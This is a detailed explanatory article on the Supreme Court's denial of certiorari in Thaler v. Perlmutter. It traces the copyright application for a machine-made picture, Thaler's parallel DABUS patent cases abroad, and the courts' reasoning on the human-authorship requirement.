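# The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, and copyright in AI-generated art

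## What did Stephen Thaler ask for, and what did the Supreme Court do?

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about whether a picture that a computer system made on its own can be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, had asked the US Copyright Office to register such a picture, with his AI system as its author and himself as its owner. The Office refused because no human being had made the picture, and two federal courts upheld the refusal. Thaler then petitioned for certiorari, asking the Supreme Court to review the decision. The docket for No. 25-449, on SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page, lists the result as "Petition DENIED." The justices gave no comment, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, written for the National Constitution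 Center.

When the Supreme Court denies certiorari, it leaves the lower court's decision in place without ruling on whether that decision is right. Here it left in place *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects a work only if a human being authored it "in the first instance." Lawyers call this the human-authorship requirement. Thaler had sued Shira Perlmutter in her official capacity as Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office.

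### The picture and the application form

The picture is titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise." PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) describes train tracks leading into a stone tunnel, surrounded by dense vegetation in vivid greens and purples. Thaler calls the system that produced the picture the Creativity Machine. According to his application, the picture was completed in 2012 and first published in May 2016, years before the public had tools that turn a typed description into an image.

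Most of what followed depended on what Thaler's side entered on the form. Government lawyers later filed a certified copy in the district court with the rest of the agency's papers (Boyton, Hausken and Munnelly, 2022, *Notice of Filing Administrative Record*). The form lists the author as "Creativity Machine," domiciled in the United States, and describes what the author created as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine." The entry for whether this was a work made for hire is "Yes." The claimant, meaning the person who claims to own the copyright, is "Steven Thaler," with his first name misspelled. The entry for how the copyright passed from the author to the claimant is "Ownership of the machine." Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who certified the form and later argued the case in the courts, attached a note stating that an algorithm had "autonomously created" the artwork and that the applicant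 wanted to register it as a work for hire belonging to the machine's owner.

Thaler wanted a ruling on machine authorship, and he wrote an application that left the Office no other ground on which to decide. Someone who only wanted a certificate would not have filled in the form this way, as Abbott all but said when he asked the Office to reconsider. He wrote that anyone in control of such a machine could register its output by listing themselves as the author, and that the Office knew about this picture's origin only because the applicant had disclosed it. The Office eventually replied that knowingly false statements in an application are a crime and that the Register can cancel an invalid registration.

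Accounts of the case disagree about when Thaler filed his application. The D.C. Circuit dated it to May 19, 2019, citing page 43 of the appendix that Thaler's lawyers had submitted. That page, the second sheet of the application form, lists May 19, 2019 as the "Registration Decision Date". Lower down, Abbott's certification is dated November 3, 2018, which is also the application date on the first sheet. *Appellant's Appendix* (Abbott and Lamoureux, 2024) reproduces in full the Office's final letter on the matter, which also dates the filing to November 3, 2018, as do Thaler's complaint and his petition to the Supreme Court. The D.C. Circuit probably read the wrong line. It is unclear what happened on May 19, 2019, since the Office did not send its refusal until August, but the ruling does not depend on the date.

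### What copyright protects, and why it needs an author

Copyright covers "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible form, such as a canvas, a printed page or a computer file. To be original, a work must show at least a minimal degree of creativity, and the author must have created it independently rather than copied it. Beauty, market value and hard work don't affect whether a work is original, as the examiner who refused Thaler's application pointed out in the refusal letter, so the quality of "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" was not at issue. Copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so a painter can stop others from copying a picture of a tunnel but cannot stop them from painting tunnels. Within those limits, the owner has exclusive rights, including the rights to copy the work and to prepare adaptations of it.

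Under the 1976 Act, copyright belongs to the author as soon as the author creates and fixes the work, without any application. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Who counts as the author therefore determines whether copyright exists, who first owns it, and usually when it ends. If a work has no author in the Act's sense, anyone may copy it freely. Abbott complained to the Office that under its rule computer-generated works "automatically enter the public domain." Congress never defined "author" in the Act, which gave Thaler room to make his case.

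Copyright exists without registration, but registration has practical benefits that may explain why someone would spend more than seven years seeking it. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, the federal government's lawyers, described these benefits in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* in January 2026, when they asked the Supreme Court to turn the case away. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue an infringer in federal court until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. Registering before the infringement can also be a condition of certain monetary remedies, chiefly statutory damages (sums a court may award without proof of actual loss) and attorney's fees. A certificate of registration can also serve as prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid, which means that a court may presume so until the other side shows otherwise.

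An applicant can sue for infringement even after the Copyright Office refuses registration, so Thaler could have waited for someone to copy the picture and sued that person. Instead, he sued the Office under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. In such a suit, judges review the agency's decision using only the material the agency had. The Office had 37 pages, in which Thaler's side had stated several times that the work lacked "traditional human authorship." When he later argued in court that he had directed the machine himself, the judges held that he had raised the point too late.

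The "Yes" in the box for work made for hire refers to an exception to the usual rule that the author is the person who made the work. Under the Act, the exception covers works that employees prepare within the scope of their jobs, and certain commissioned works if both parties sign a written agreement that the work is made for hire. The employer or commissioner is then "considered the author" and owns the copyright from the start, so a film studio can be the legal author of what its staff create. Because a company has no lifespan to count from, the copyright lasts for 95 years from first publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

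Thaler relied on this rule to claim the copyright in his machine's work, because Abbott had conceded that a machine cannot own anything. He also used the rule to argue that a computer can be an author, since the law has treated companies, which are not human, as authors for over a century. As an alternative basis for his ownership, he argued from property law that whoever owns a machine should own what it makes, just as whoever owns a cow owns its calf.

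### Seven years of refusals

If the Copyright Office refuses an application, the applicant can ask it to reconsider up to twice. The applicant must send each request within three months of the refusal. The Registration Program, the part of the Office that examines applications, reviews the first request. The second goes to the Review Board, which consists of the Register of Copyrights and the Office's General Counsel, or people they designate, and a third member whom the Register appoints. The Board's decision is the agency's final one, and only then can the applicant sue. When Thaler began, the first request cost $250 and the second $500. By March 2020 the Office had raised the fees to $350 and $700.

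Thaler used both chances, and the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. In a letter of August 2019, the examiner quoted the phrase "created autonomously by machine" from Thaler's own form and concluded that the work lacked the human authorship a claim requires. Abbott agreed that the work had no human author but objected to the requirement. He argued that no statute stated it and that the Office was relying on remarks in Supreme Court opinions from the "Gilded Age," when judges were considering cameras and AI did not exist. He added that copyright in machine-made works would encourage people to build creative machines, even though the machines themselves do not respond to money.

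The Registration Program upheld its refusal. It relied on the Compendium, the Office's published manual of registration practice, which excludes works that a machine produces automatically without enough creative input from a person, and it noted that Thaler had offered no evidence of such input. His second request largely repeated the first, and the Review Board took more than twenty months to decide it. In its letter of February 14, 2022, which Abbott and Lamoureux included in the appendix, the Board told him that he had to either show that a human had authored the picture or persuade the Office to abandon "a century of copyright jurisprudence." He had done neither. The Board also rejected the work-for-hire theory because a machine cannot enter into an employment contract or sign a commissioning agreement. It added that, in any case, the doctrine concerns who owns a work and cannot supply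 the human authorship that copyright requires. Perlmutter was one of the three members who decided the request, and less than four months later Thaler sued, naming her as the first defendant.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2018 | Thaler applies to register the picture |
| August 12, 2019 | An examiner at the Copyright Office refuses |
| September 2019 | Thaler makes his first request for reconsideration (the letter bears two dates, September 8 and 23) |
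| March 30, 2020 | The Registration Program refuses again |
| May 27, 2020 | Thaler makes his second request |
| February 14, 2022 | The Review Board upholds the refusal, ending the agency stage |
| June 2, 2022 | Thaler sues in the federal district court in Washington |
| August 18, 2023 | Judge Beryl Howell rules for the Copyright Office |
| March 18, 2025 | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit affirm Howell's ruling |
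| May 12, 2025 | The D.C. Circuit declines to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court |
| October 9, 2025 | Thaler petitions the Supreme Court |
| March 2, 2026 | The Supreme Court denies certiorari |

The government at first waived its right to respond to the petition, and the Court scheduled the case for the justices' private conference of December 12, 2025. On November 26, the Court asked the government to respond, which delayed the decision. The government filed its response on January 23, 2026, and Thaler replied in February. The Court then scheduled the petition for its February 27 conference and denied it on March 2.

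The two sides worded the question for the Supreme Court differently. Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked whether copyright can cover AI output made without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person." That wording leaves room for a person who contributed in an untraditional or indirect way, such as by building the machine or starting it. The government's question was narrower. It asked whether the D.C. Circuit had correctly upheld the refusal to register an image "for which no human author had been identified," which matched the claim Thaler had made in his application.

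Thaler told the Copyright Office that no person had contributed any creative expression to "A Recent Entrance to Paradise," so his application raised only the question of whether a work with no human author can have copyright. In an AI-assisted work, a person uses AI as a tool and also contributes expression, so the question is whether that contribution is enough to make the person an author. The Review Board expressly left that question undecided because Thaler had not asked it.

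## Who is Stephen Thaler, and how has his campaign for machine authors and inventors fared?

Stephen Thaler's attempt to register copyright in a picture was part of a larger campaign. He filed the copyright application between two UK patent applications for inventions he later credited to an AI system called DABUS. The first, filed on October 17, 2018, was for a food container, and the second, filed on November 7, was for a flashing emergency beacon. The High Court of England and Wales gives both dates in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), one of many rulings that followed. Thaler eventually sought patents on the two inventions in 18 jurisdictions, with more varied results than he had with the picture.

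### What Thaler and his lawyer want

Thaler is the founder and chief executive of Imagination Engines. His lawyer, Ryan Abbott, is also a physician and a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey in England. In 2018 the two men started the Artificial Inventor Project to seek intellectual property rights in what Thaler's machines produce, as Tehranchi and Huang recount in *Can Artificial Intelligence Systems Make Patented Inventions?* Lawyers in more than a dozen countries have worked on the project's cases without pay, according to its *Team* page.

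Abbott set out the legal theory in a 2016 article, "I Think, Therefore I Invent," before he had the test cases. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources* page, his scholarship is the basis for the whole effort. Besides the incentive argument he made to the Copyright Office, he maintains that applicants should disclose the machine's role. In *The Artificial Inventor Project*, an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization's magazine, Abbott (2019) described the DABUS inventions as ones for which "no natural person, as traditionally defined, qualifies as an inventor."

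Neither man has asked for DABUS to own anything. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page, last updated on March 6, 2026, states that the machine has no rights and that its owner should hold the patents. The project's concern about credit is for other people, because a person who claims a machine's invention as their own gets the same standing as someone who did the inventive work. The project also makes a commercial argument. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from clinical testing rather than discovering the compound, so a company that cannot patent a drug because an AI system found it may have no reason to pay for the trials.

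The University of Surrey announced the filings in *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*. It argued that most countries had limited inventorship to humans to stop companies from claiming to be inventors, and that this was no reason to deny protection to the output of machines.

Thaler himself seems to have a grander aim. DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience," and his paper explaining it is titled "Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI." After the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, he told CNET that he saw "a philosophical milestone rather than a defeat," as Gallaga (2026) reported in *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer as Supreme Court Stays Mum*. No court has had to decide whether DABUS is sentient, and Abbott's legal arguments don't depend on its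 being sentient.

### How the machines work, by Thaler's account

Thaler patented the basic design in the 1990s. He cites US patent 5,659,666, issued in 1997, as one of three patent publications describing how DABUS and a Creativity Machine work. The design uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple linked units. Training adjusts the strength of the links until the network reproduces the patterns in its examples.

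A Creativity Machine in this sense has two neural networks. An operator trains one on examples from some field, such as images or designs, and then disturbs it by randomly changing its connections while it runs. With slight disturbance, the network mostly reproduces what it has learned. With more, it produces variations and combinations that were not among its examples, and with too much, it produces nonsense. The other network has learned to score results for usefulness or appeal. It picks out the best candidates, and its scores can also be used to adjust the disturbance. Thaler bases his claim of machine creativity on this combination of random variation and automatic selection.

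DABUS has many networks instead of two. The law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein describes it as a set of linked modules, trained in a general field, that propose and test new designs. According to Thaler, each module stores a piece of knowledge, and random disturbances make the modules join into chains and separate again. A chain can represent an idea and link to other modules that represent its consequences. A chain for a container with a bumpy wall might connect with one for a better grip. The system strengthens chains with favorable consequences and lets the others fade, so it needs no separate critic. Thaler told the New Zealand authorities that the process ultimately involved "unsupervised generative learning," according to the law firm Bell Gully. Unsupervised learning uses examples that nobody has labeled with right answers.

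Such a system could plausibly produce things its operator did not foresee, but Thaler claimed much more than that about the two inventions. In a statement filed with several patent offices, he said that he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem or trained it on any special data relevant to the inventions, and that the machine, not a person, had recognized that the results were new and important.

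No court or patent office has checked whether DABUS really created the inventions. Lord Kitchin, writing for the UK Supreme Court in 2023, noted that the question had "never been investigated." The British patent office had no power to question Thaler's factual statements, so the judges assumed they were true. The European Patent Office does not verify who invented what either. A subcommittee of epi, the professional body for European patent attorneys, complained in 2021 that nobody had explained the machine's contribution and that it "appears spurious."

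Thaler's opponents had little reason to test his account, because they argued that a machine cannot be an inventor even if it does all the work. So although the DABUS judgments are good evidence of what the law requires, they are not evidence that a machine invented anything.

### Which machine made the picture, and what did Thaler do?

Accounts of the Supreme Court's decision differ on which system produced "A Recent Entrance to Paradise." Bomboy names the Creativity Machine, as Thaler did in his application. Two law firms, Holland & Knight (Schneider 2026, *The Final Word?*) and Baker Botts (*Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI*), name DABUS.

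The application is the better evidence because Thaler's side certified it to the government and the courts reviewed it. The mix-up is understandable, since Thaler uses "Creativity Machine" both as the name of a system and as a label for a type of system. On his British patent forms he claimed his rights "by ownership of the creativity machine DABUS." He also spoke of DABUS when CNET asked him about the copyright case. But he dates the picture to 2012, and the publication about DABUS among the three he cites is from 2015, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that DABUS didn't make the picture.

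Thaler has also given accounts of his own role that are hard to reconcile. He told the Copyright Office that the machine had worked autonomously, but argued in district court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI." In March 2026, he moved back toward his original position. The law firm Mayer Brown's client alert *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* had described him as a computer scientist "who provided prompts to his AI system" and left the resulting image unedited. After Thaler spoke with the firm's lawyers, they issued a corrected alert dated March 11, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), with his statement that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image.

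The accounts conflict less if "directed" means only that Thaler built the system, trained it and set it running. The operator of a machine of the kind he patented in the 1990s chooses the training examples and sets the level of disturbance, but doesn't need to type a prompt. Such choices could matter to authorship, because someone who carefully picks the training images, or picks one picture out of thousands, has done more than someone who only switches the machine on. Thaler gave the Copyright Office no evidence that he had made either kind of selection. His 2026 statement agrees with the application, while the account he gave in court differs from both and is the only one that might have made him the author.

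### The DABUS patent cases

The food container has a wall with a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges that repeats at different scales. According to the application, the pattern lets containers lock together, improves grip and helps heat pass through. The beacon flashes about four times a second in an irregular pattern meant to stand out from other lights. The project reports that both inventions passed the British office's preliminary examination for novelty and inventiveness before Thaler named DABUS as the inventor, so the disputes that followed were about the inventor rather than the merits of the inventions.

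| Jurisdiction | Main decisions | Holding | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Circuit, August 5, 2022 | An inventor must be a human being | Final; Supreme Court denied certiorari on April 24, 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 20, 2023; High Court, September 1, 2025 | DABUS cannot be an inventor; Thaler could not name himself while still crediting DABUS | Final; Court of Appeal declined to hear the second case |
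| European Patent Office | Boards of Appeal, December 21, 2021 and February 5, 2026 | A machine cannot be an inventor; Thaler's later forms contradicted each other | Both appeals dismissed; a further application filed |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 11, 2024 | The inventor must be human, but Thaler may name himself and mention DABUS | Back at the patent office for examination |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, June 26, 2025 | DABUS cannot be the inventor, but Thaler can | Final; the application can proceed |
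| Australia | Federal Court, July 30, 2021; Full Court, April 13, 2022 | A single judge accepted an AI inventor; the Full Court reversed | Final; High Court refused to hear an appeal on November 11, 2022 |
| South Africa | Patent office, July 2021 | Patent granted with DABUS as inventor | Issued |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 30, 2025 | Only inventions made by human beings can receive patents | Final; Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on March 4, 2026 |
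| Canada | Patent Appeal Board and Commissioner of Patents, 2025 | An inventor must be a human being | On appeal; Federal Court hearing expected in the second half of 2026 |
| New Zealand | High Court, March 17, 2023 | An inventor must be a human being | Court of Appeal hearing set for February 24, 2026 |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court, May 16, 2024 | An inventor must be a human being | On appeal as of March 2026 |

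The project's list also includes final refusals in Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and refusals under appeal in China and Brazil. As of March 2026, India and Singapore had not yet decided.

South Africa is the only place where Thaler obtained a patent that names a machine as its inventor, and he obtained it without a ruling on whether a machine can be one. The country's patent office checks that an application's paperwork is in order, but not whether the invention deserves a patent. The project points out that the paperwork includes naming an inventor, so the office did accept the entry, but nobody there had to defend it against an objection. The Chinese intellectual property firm Kangxin called the significance of the grant "certainly overblown" in *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*.

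A week or so later, Thaler won a more substantial victory in Australia, where Justice Beach of the Federal Court held that an AI system could be an inventor under Australian law and that its owner had the clearest claim to the patent. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision nine months later.

Thaler also had to explain how he, rather than the machine, came to own the inventions. He used the same property-law argument as in the copyright case, that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court held that this principle, called accession, does not apply to intangible things such as inventions. In Japan he based a similar argument on the Civil Code's rules about who owns the fruits of property. The Intellectual Property High Court rejected it, according to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, partly because DABUS was not a tangible thing that he could possess.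 The court left it to the legislature to decide whether AI inventions should receive patents. When Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal, two days after the US Supreme Court's denial, Japan's Software Information Center (SOFTIC) also called for the legislature to settle the question.

Judges in New Zealand and the UK also confined themselves to the existing statutes. The High Court of New Zealand thought that expanding the definition of an inventor was a job for Parliament. Clive Elliott, Thaler's lawyer there, countered that Parliament already knew about AI when it passed the Patents Act in 2013 and did not exclude it, as RNZ reported in *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?* The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "DABUS is not a person at all," according to Insurance Journal (2023), but did not decide whether advances made by an autonomous machine should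 be patentable.

### Naming Thaler in place of the machine

Lord Kitchin of the UK Supreme Court also observed that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool," and that if he had, the outcome "might well have been different." At the hearing, the patent office's lawyer had told the judges that if the original form had named Thaler, "there would have been no objection, we wouldn't be here today." Abbott had made much the same point to the US Copyright Office.

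Two days after the judgment, Thaler filed a new form naming himself as the inventor in a related British application. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria." The official who heard the case rejected what he called "this latest change of mind," and the High Court upheld the decision in September 2025.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had meanwhile allowed a similar combination. It agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but set a low bar for what that person must do. According to the European Patent Office's *T 0528/25* (2026), the German court required a contribution that significantly influenced the overall success, but did not consider its type or intensity decisive. Thaler could therefore name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court considered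 the addition legally irrelevant, and therefore no reason to reject the application. Thaler does not yet have a German patent on this basis, but he does have a German utility model, granted in 2022. This is a shorter-lived right that the patent office registers without checking whether the invention is new.

The Swiss court reached a similar result by examining Thaler's role more closely. It found that he had at least helped to provide data and train DABUS, had accepted the finished solutions, and had recognized that they amounted to an invention. That last finding is hard to reconcile with Thaler's own statement that the machine recognized the invention.

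In February 2026 a Board of Appeal at the European Patent Office agreed with the German court on the law but ruled against Thaler. The Board reasoned that developing an invention with AI always requires some human input, so in principle an applicant can find a person to name. It declined to decide how much input is enough. Thaler lost because he had named himself on the form and credited DABUS in the attachment, and the Board could not tell which of them he meant to name as the inventor. The wording that the German court had accepted also failed, in part because the European form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor, whereas the German form also contained an express statement that the applicant was the inventor.

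His lawyers eventually submitted a form with only his name on it, about three weeks before the hearing. The Board refused to consider it because the examiners had twice invited him to file a new request in 2024 and he had declined. Thaler has another European application on file, according to the blog Just Patent Law (2026), so he may still be able to submit a form with only his name there.

Germany and Switzerland have given Abbott a good part of what he wanted in practice. Both offer a way to patent what an AI system produces and, in Germany at least, to disclose the system's role, but neither recognizes a machine as an inventor. A German-style approach would be risky in the United States, where an inventor must have conceived the invention, not merely caused it, and where a false statement about who conceived it can be a crime.

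### Inventors and authors in US law

Thaler lost his American patent case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases from across the country. The court relied mainly on the text of the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual." A "person" in a US statute can be a corporation, but the Supreme Court has held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The Federal Circuit found "no ambiguity" in the word, as Foley & Lardner (2022) explained. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2023, as Managing IP reported in *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*, almost three years before it declined to hear his copyright case over the picture.

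The Copyright Act has no such definition of "author," and it lets a company count as one. Under patent law, a company can own an invention but cannot be its inventor. Thaler's argument from corporate authorship therefore had some basis in the Copyright Act but none in the Patent Act, so *Thaler v. Vidal* could not by itself settle the copyright case.

Like the copyright case, *Thaler v. Vidal* left open how much a person must contribute when using AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office tried to answer that question for inventions in revised guidance of November 2025, which compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and kept conception as the test of who is an inventor. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who only describes a desired result has not conceived a way of achieving it.

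Nixon Peabody, another law firm, gave its clients an example of when a person might count as the inventor of something found with AI, which the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). If a researcher gives an AI system genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet specified conditions, the record helps show that the machine was carrying out a human plan. A researcher who asks it to find every possible therapy in a body of cancer data would need to show further creative work afterward, such as selecting and testing the results. The firm also warned that if even one of a patent's claims lacks a human inventor, a court may strike down the whole patent. The Patent Office's guidance does not bind judges, and as of November 2026 none had ruled on its approach.

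## Why did the lower courts hold that a machine cannot be an author?

A statutory definition decided Thaler's American patent case, but the Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges in his copyright case had to work out the word's meaning from the rest of the Act, from history and from earlier cases. In August 2023, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington relied mainly on the history of copyright. In March 2025, Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, relied mainly on the wording of the Act.

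### Judge Howell's "bedrock requirement"

Much of Thaler's brief set out ways the machine's copyright could have passed to him. Howell wrote that these arguments "put the cart before the horse," because if the Copyright Office was right that the picture had no author, no copyright had ever existed for him to own. She therefore passed over them and began with the Office's decision.

Howell then considered who can be an author. Dictionaries describe an author as the source or creator of an intellectual or artistic work, so she read the Act to require an originator capable of creative labor. She turned to history to decide whether that originator must be human, and concluded that human authorship is "a bedrock requirement of copyright." Thaler had argued that copyright has often expanded to cover new technology. Howell agreed, noting that Congress had extended the Act to any medium "now known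 or later developed." But in her view each expansion had covered a new way for people to express themselves, and none had reached works made without "any guiding human hand."

Howell's argument from the Copyright Act of 1909 is weaker than she made it sound. When Congress replaced that Act in 1976, it meant to keep the earlier standard for original works "without change." Howell concluded that the 1909 Act, which allowed a "person" to secure copyright, was "unambiguously limited to the works of human creators." But "person" in a US statute can include a company, so the word alone does not prove that the Act was limited to humans. Millett did not use this argument.

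Howell also declined to consider whether a non-human sentient being might count as a person. She quoted the law professor Justin Hughes, who wrote that copyright law will be "the least of our problems" if refugees from an intergalactic war ever land on Earth.

### Seven clues in the Copyright Act

The D.C. Circuit considered the question afresh. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, even if an agency administers it. Millett therefore began with the Act itself and used the Copyright Office's long-held view only as evidence of what Congress had meant. She pointed to seven features of the Act that in her view fit people and not machines, though they vary a good deal in strength.

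Millett's first argument was about ownership. Under section 201(a), copyright "vests initially in the author," which makes the author the first owner of that property. She reasoned that a machine cannot be an author because it cannot own property. This was hard for Thaler to dispute because Abbott had already conceded that a machine cannot own anything.

Section 302(a) sets the usual length of a copyright at the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life in that sense. Works made for hire instead have a fixed term of 95 or 120 years. Millett noted that the Act uses the same figures to presume that an author has died when the date of death is unknown, and she took this to mean that even the fixed term approximates a human lifespan. That may be right, but the fixed term also shows that a copyright's length need not depend on anyone's death.

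The argument about heirs comes from section 203, which lets authors cancel a transfer of their copyright after about 35 years. If the author has died, the right passes to a widow or widower, children and grandchildren, and machines have no such relatives. The full text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, weakens this argument, because Congress provided for authors with no surviving family, whose executors hold the right, and excluded works made for hire from the section.

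Section 204(a) is poor evidence about who can be an author. It requires a signed document to transfer a copyright, and a machine can't sign one, so the section would have stopped the Creativity Machine from selling Thaler its copyright. But the signature must come from the owner of the rights or the owner's agent, and the section does not mention the author. It also exempts transfers "by operation of law," meaning those that happen automatically under a legal rule, and Thaler claimed the copyright that way, as the owner of the machine.

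Section 104(a) protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile, and Millett observed that machines have neither. (Thaler's application had listed the United States as the Creativity Machine's domicile.) This is probably the weakest of the seven, because a rule that nationality doesn't matter hardly implies that every author must have one.

The definition of a joint work in section 101 requires two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions into a single whole. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," Millett wrote, without citing any authority. Even if she is right, the definition applies only to works with more than one author, and Thaler had named only one.

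Finally, the Act treats machines as tools. Section 117, for example, has rules for the "owner" of a machine who has it maintained or repaired. If a machine could also be an author, the word "machine" would refer both to the creator of a work and to the creator's equipment. This is good evidence of how the present Act fits together, but weaker evidence of what Congress thought in 1976. The original section 117, reprinted in *Computer Intellectual Property Claims* (Keplinger, 1977), only froze the existing law on computer uses of copyrighted works. Congress replaced it in 1980 and did not add the rules about a machine's owner until 1998.

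### Putting "machine" in place of "author"

Thaler relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something," which could include a machine. Millett answered that a court has to ask how Congress used the word, and should presume that it means the same thing throughout the Act. She tested his reading by substituting "machine" for "author." The table shows her test applied to five provisions and then to a company, which the law already treats as an author when its employees create a work.

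| Provision | With a machine as author | With a company as author |
|---|---|---|
| Section 302(a), duration | Copyright lasts for the machine's life and 70 years after its death | A company has no lifespan, but section 302(c) sets a fixed term |
| Section 203(a)(2), heirs | A dead machine's widow or children can cancel its transfers | A company has no heirs, but the section excludes works made for hire |
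| Section 104(a), unpublished works | The machine's nationality and domicile do not matter | A company can have a domicile |
| Section 101, joint works | Two machines must intend to merge their contributions | People form intentions on the company's behalf |
| Section 117, computer programs | An author can be something that another author owns and repairs | A company can own and repair machines |

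Millett's test gives several absurd results for machines, as Millett intended, but it cannot show that every legal author is a human being, because a company also has no widow and no life and death of the kind that section 302(a) requires. Companies differ from machines in that Congress wrote rules for them. It said who owns what their employees create, set a separate term for those works, and excluded them from the section on heirs. It did none of this for machines, so a court that accepted a machine as an author would have to decide for itself who first owns the copyright and when it ends. The lack of such rules is better evidence for the court's reading than the absurd results are.

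### Do the clues add up?

Millett conceded that none of the seven provisions states a condition that every author must meet. People with no children or no fixed home can be authors. Married women could also be authors in the nineteenth century, even though the doctrine of coverture prevented them from owning property, including copyrights. Millett cited *Belford, Clarke & Co. v. Scribner*, an 1892 case in which the Supreme Court recognized a married woman, Mrs. Terhune, as the author of a book.

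Mrs. Terhune's example is hard to reconcile with Millett's statement three pages earlier that an entity unable to own property "cannot be an author under the statute." She may have meant only the current Act, but she then denied that any one of its provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship. The example also resembles Thaler's proposal in that both treat one party as the author and give the copyright to another. Mrs. Terhune was human, so her case does little to show that a machine can be an author, but it does mean that the inability to own property cannot alone rule out authorship.

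The court's case therefore rested on the combined weight of the clues. Seven independent clues would be powerful evidence, but most of these have the same explanation, that in 1976 Congress thought of authors as people and the organizations that employed them. The drafting shows what legislators assumed, not that they considered machines and decided to exclude them, and judges sometimes apply an old statute to things its drafters never imagined. Millett also did not discuss the phrase "individual author" in section 201(e). Congress probably included "individual" only to leave out employers, though the word would be unnecessary if all authors were human beings.

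Even so, the cumulative argument seems strong enough for the court's purpose. Millett needed only the best reading of the Act as it stands, not proof that Congress had thought about creative machines. Under Thaler's reading, a machine could be an author but could not be the first owner of its copyright, and that copyright would have no clear end.

### What Congress knew in 1976

Millett argued from history that "author" already meant a human author when Congress reused the word in the 1976 Act. Courts presume that Congress adopts an agency's interpretation of a term if that interpretation was "well-settled" at the time. Her evidence came from the Copyright Office and a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copying.

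Millett dated the Copyright Office's first discussion of the subject to 1966, when the Register of Copyrights told Congress that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. The Register wrote that the crucial question was whether a work was basically of human authorship, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument." Millett ended the quotation there, but the Register went on to give the alternative, that the traditional elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine." In the full sentence, which appears in the 1978 *Final Report* of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, the Register was posing a question and had not yet announced a rule.

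The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965), an internal document that Millett did not cite, would have helped her more. It records an earlier application to register computer-composed music and, that year, claims in an abstract drawing and several compilations. The examiners could not refuse a work merely because someone had used a computer, any more than they could refuse a manuscript because someone had typed it. But they expected applicants to obscure who or what had created such works, and expected to register some claims they would have refused had they known the facts. This implies that they already considered a machine's own work unregistrable, eleven years before the Act. They also foresaw Abbott's point that the Office depends on what applicants disclose.

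The Office adopted a written rule in 1973, when it stated in the Compendium that works must "owe their origin to a human agent." Millett described this as a change to the agency's regulations, which makes it sound more formal than it probably was. The preface to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices* (1967) had described the Compendium as a manual mainly for the Office's own staff and "not a book of 'rules.'" The Office had not yet written the part on works of art, where the 1973 statement would appear. When Congress passed the Act in 1976, the written requirement was three years old and was in a staff manual, so few legislators can have known of it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* (1984), which came too late to show what Congress understood in 1976, put the requirement more plainly and added that nobody can copyright what nature, plants or animals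 produce on their own.

The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) is better evidence, because Congress created it. When Congress did so at the end of 1974, it asked the commission to study new works created with computers, among other things. The Library of Congress published summaries of CONTU's early meetings before the Act passed, and Millett found no suggestion in them from any member that a computer could be an author. In its final report, CONTU saw "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes authorship to a work. It called the computer "an inert instrument," like a camera or a typewriter, that does only what a person directs it to do.

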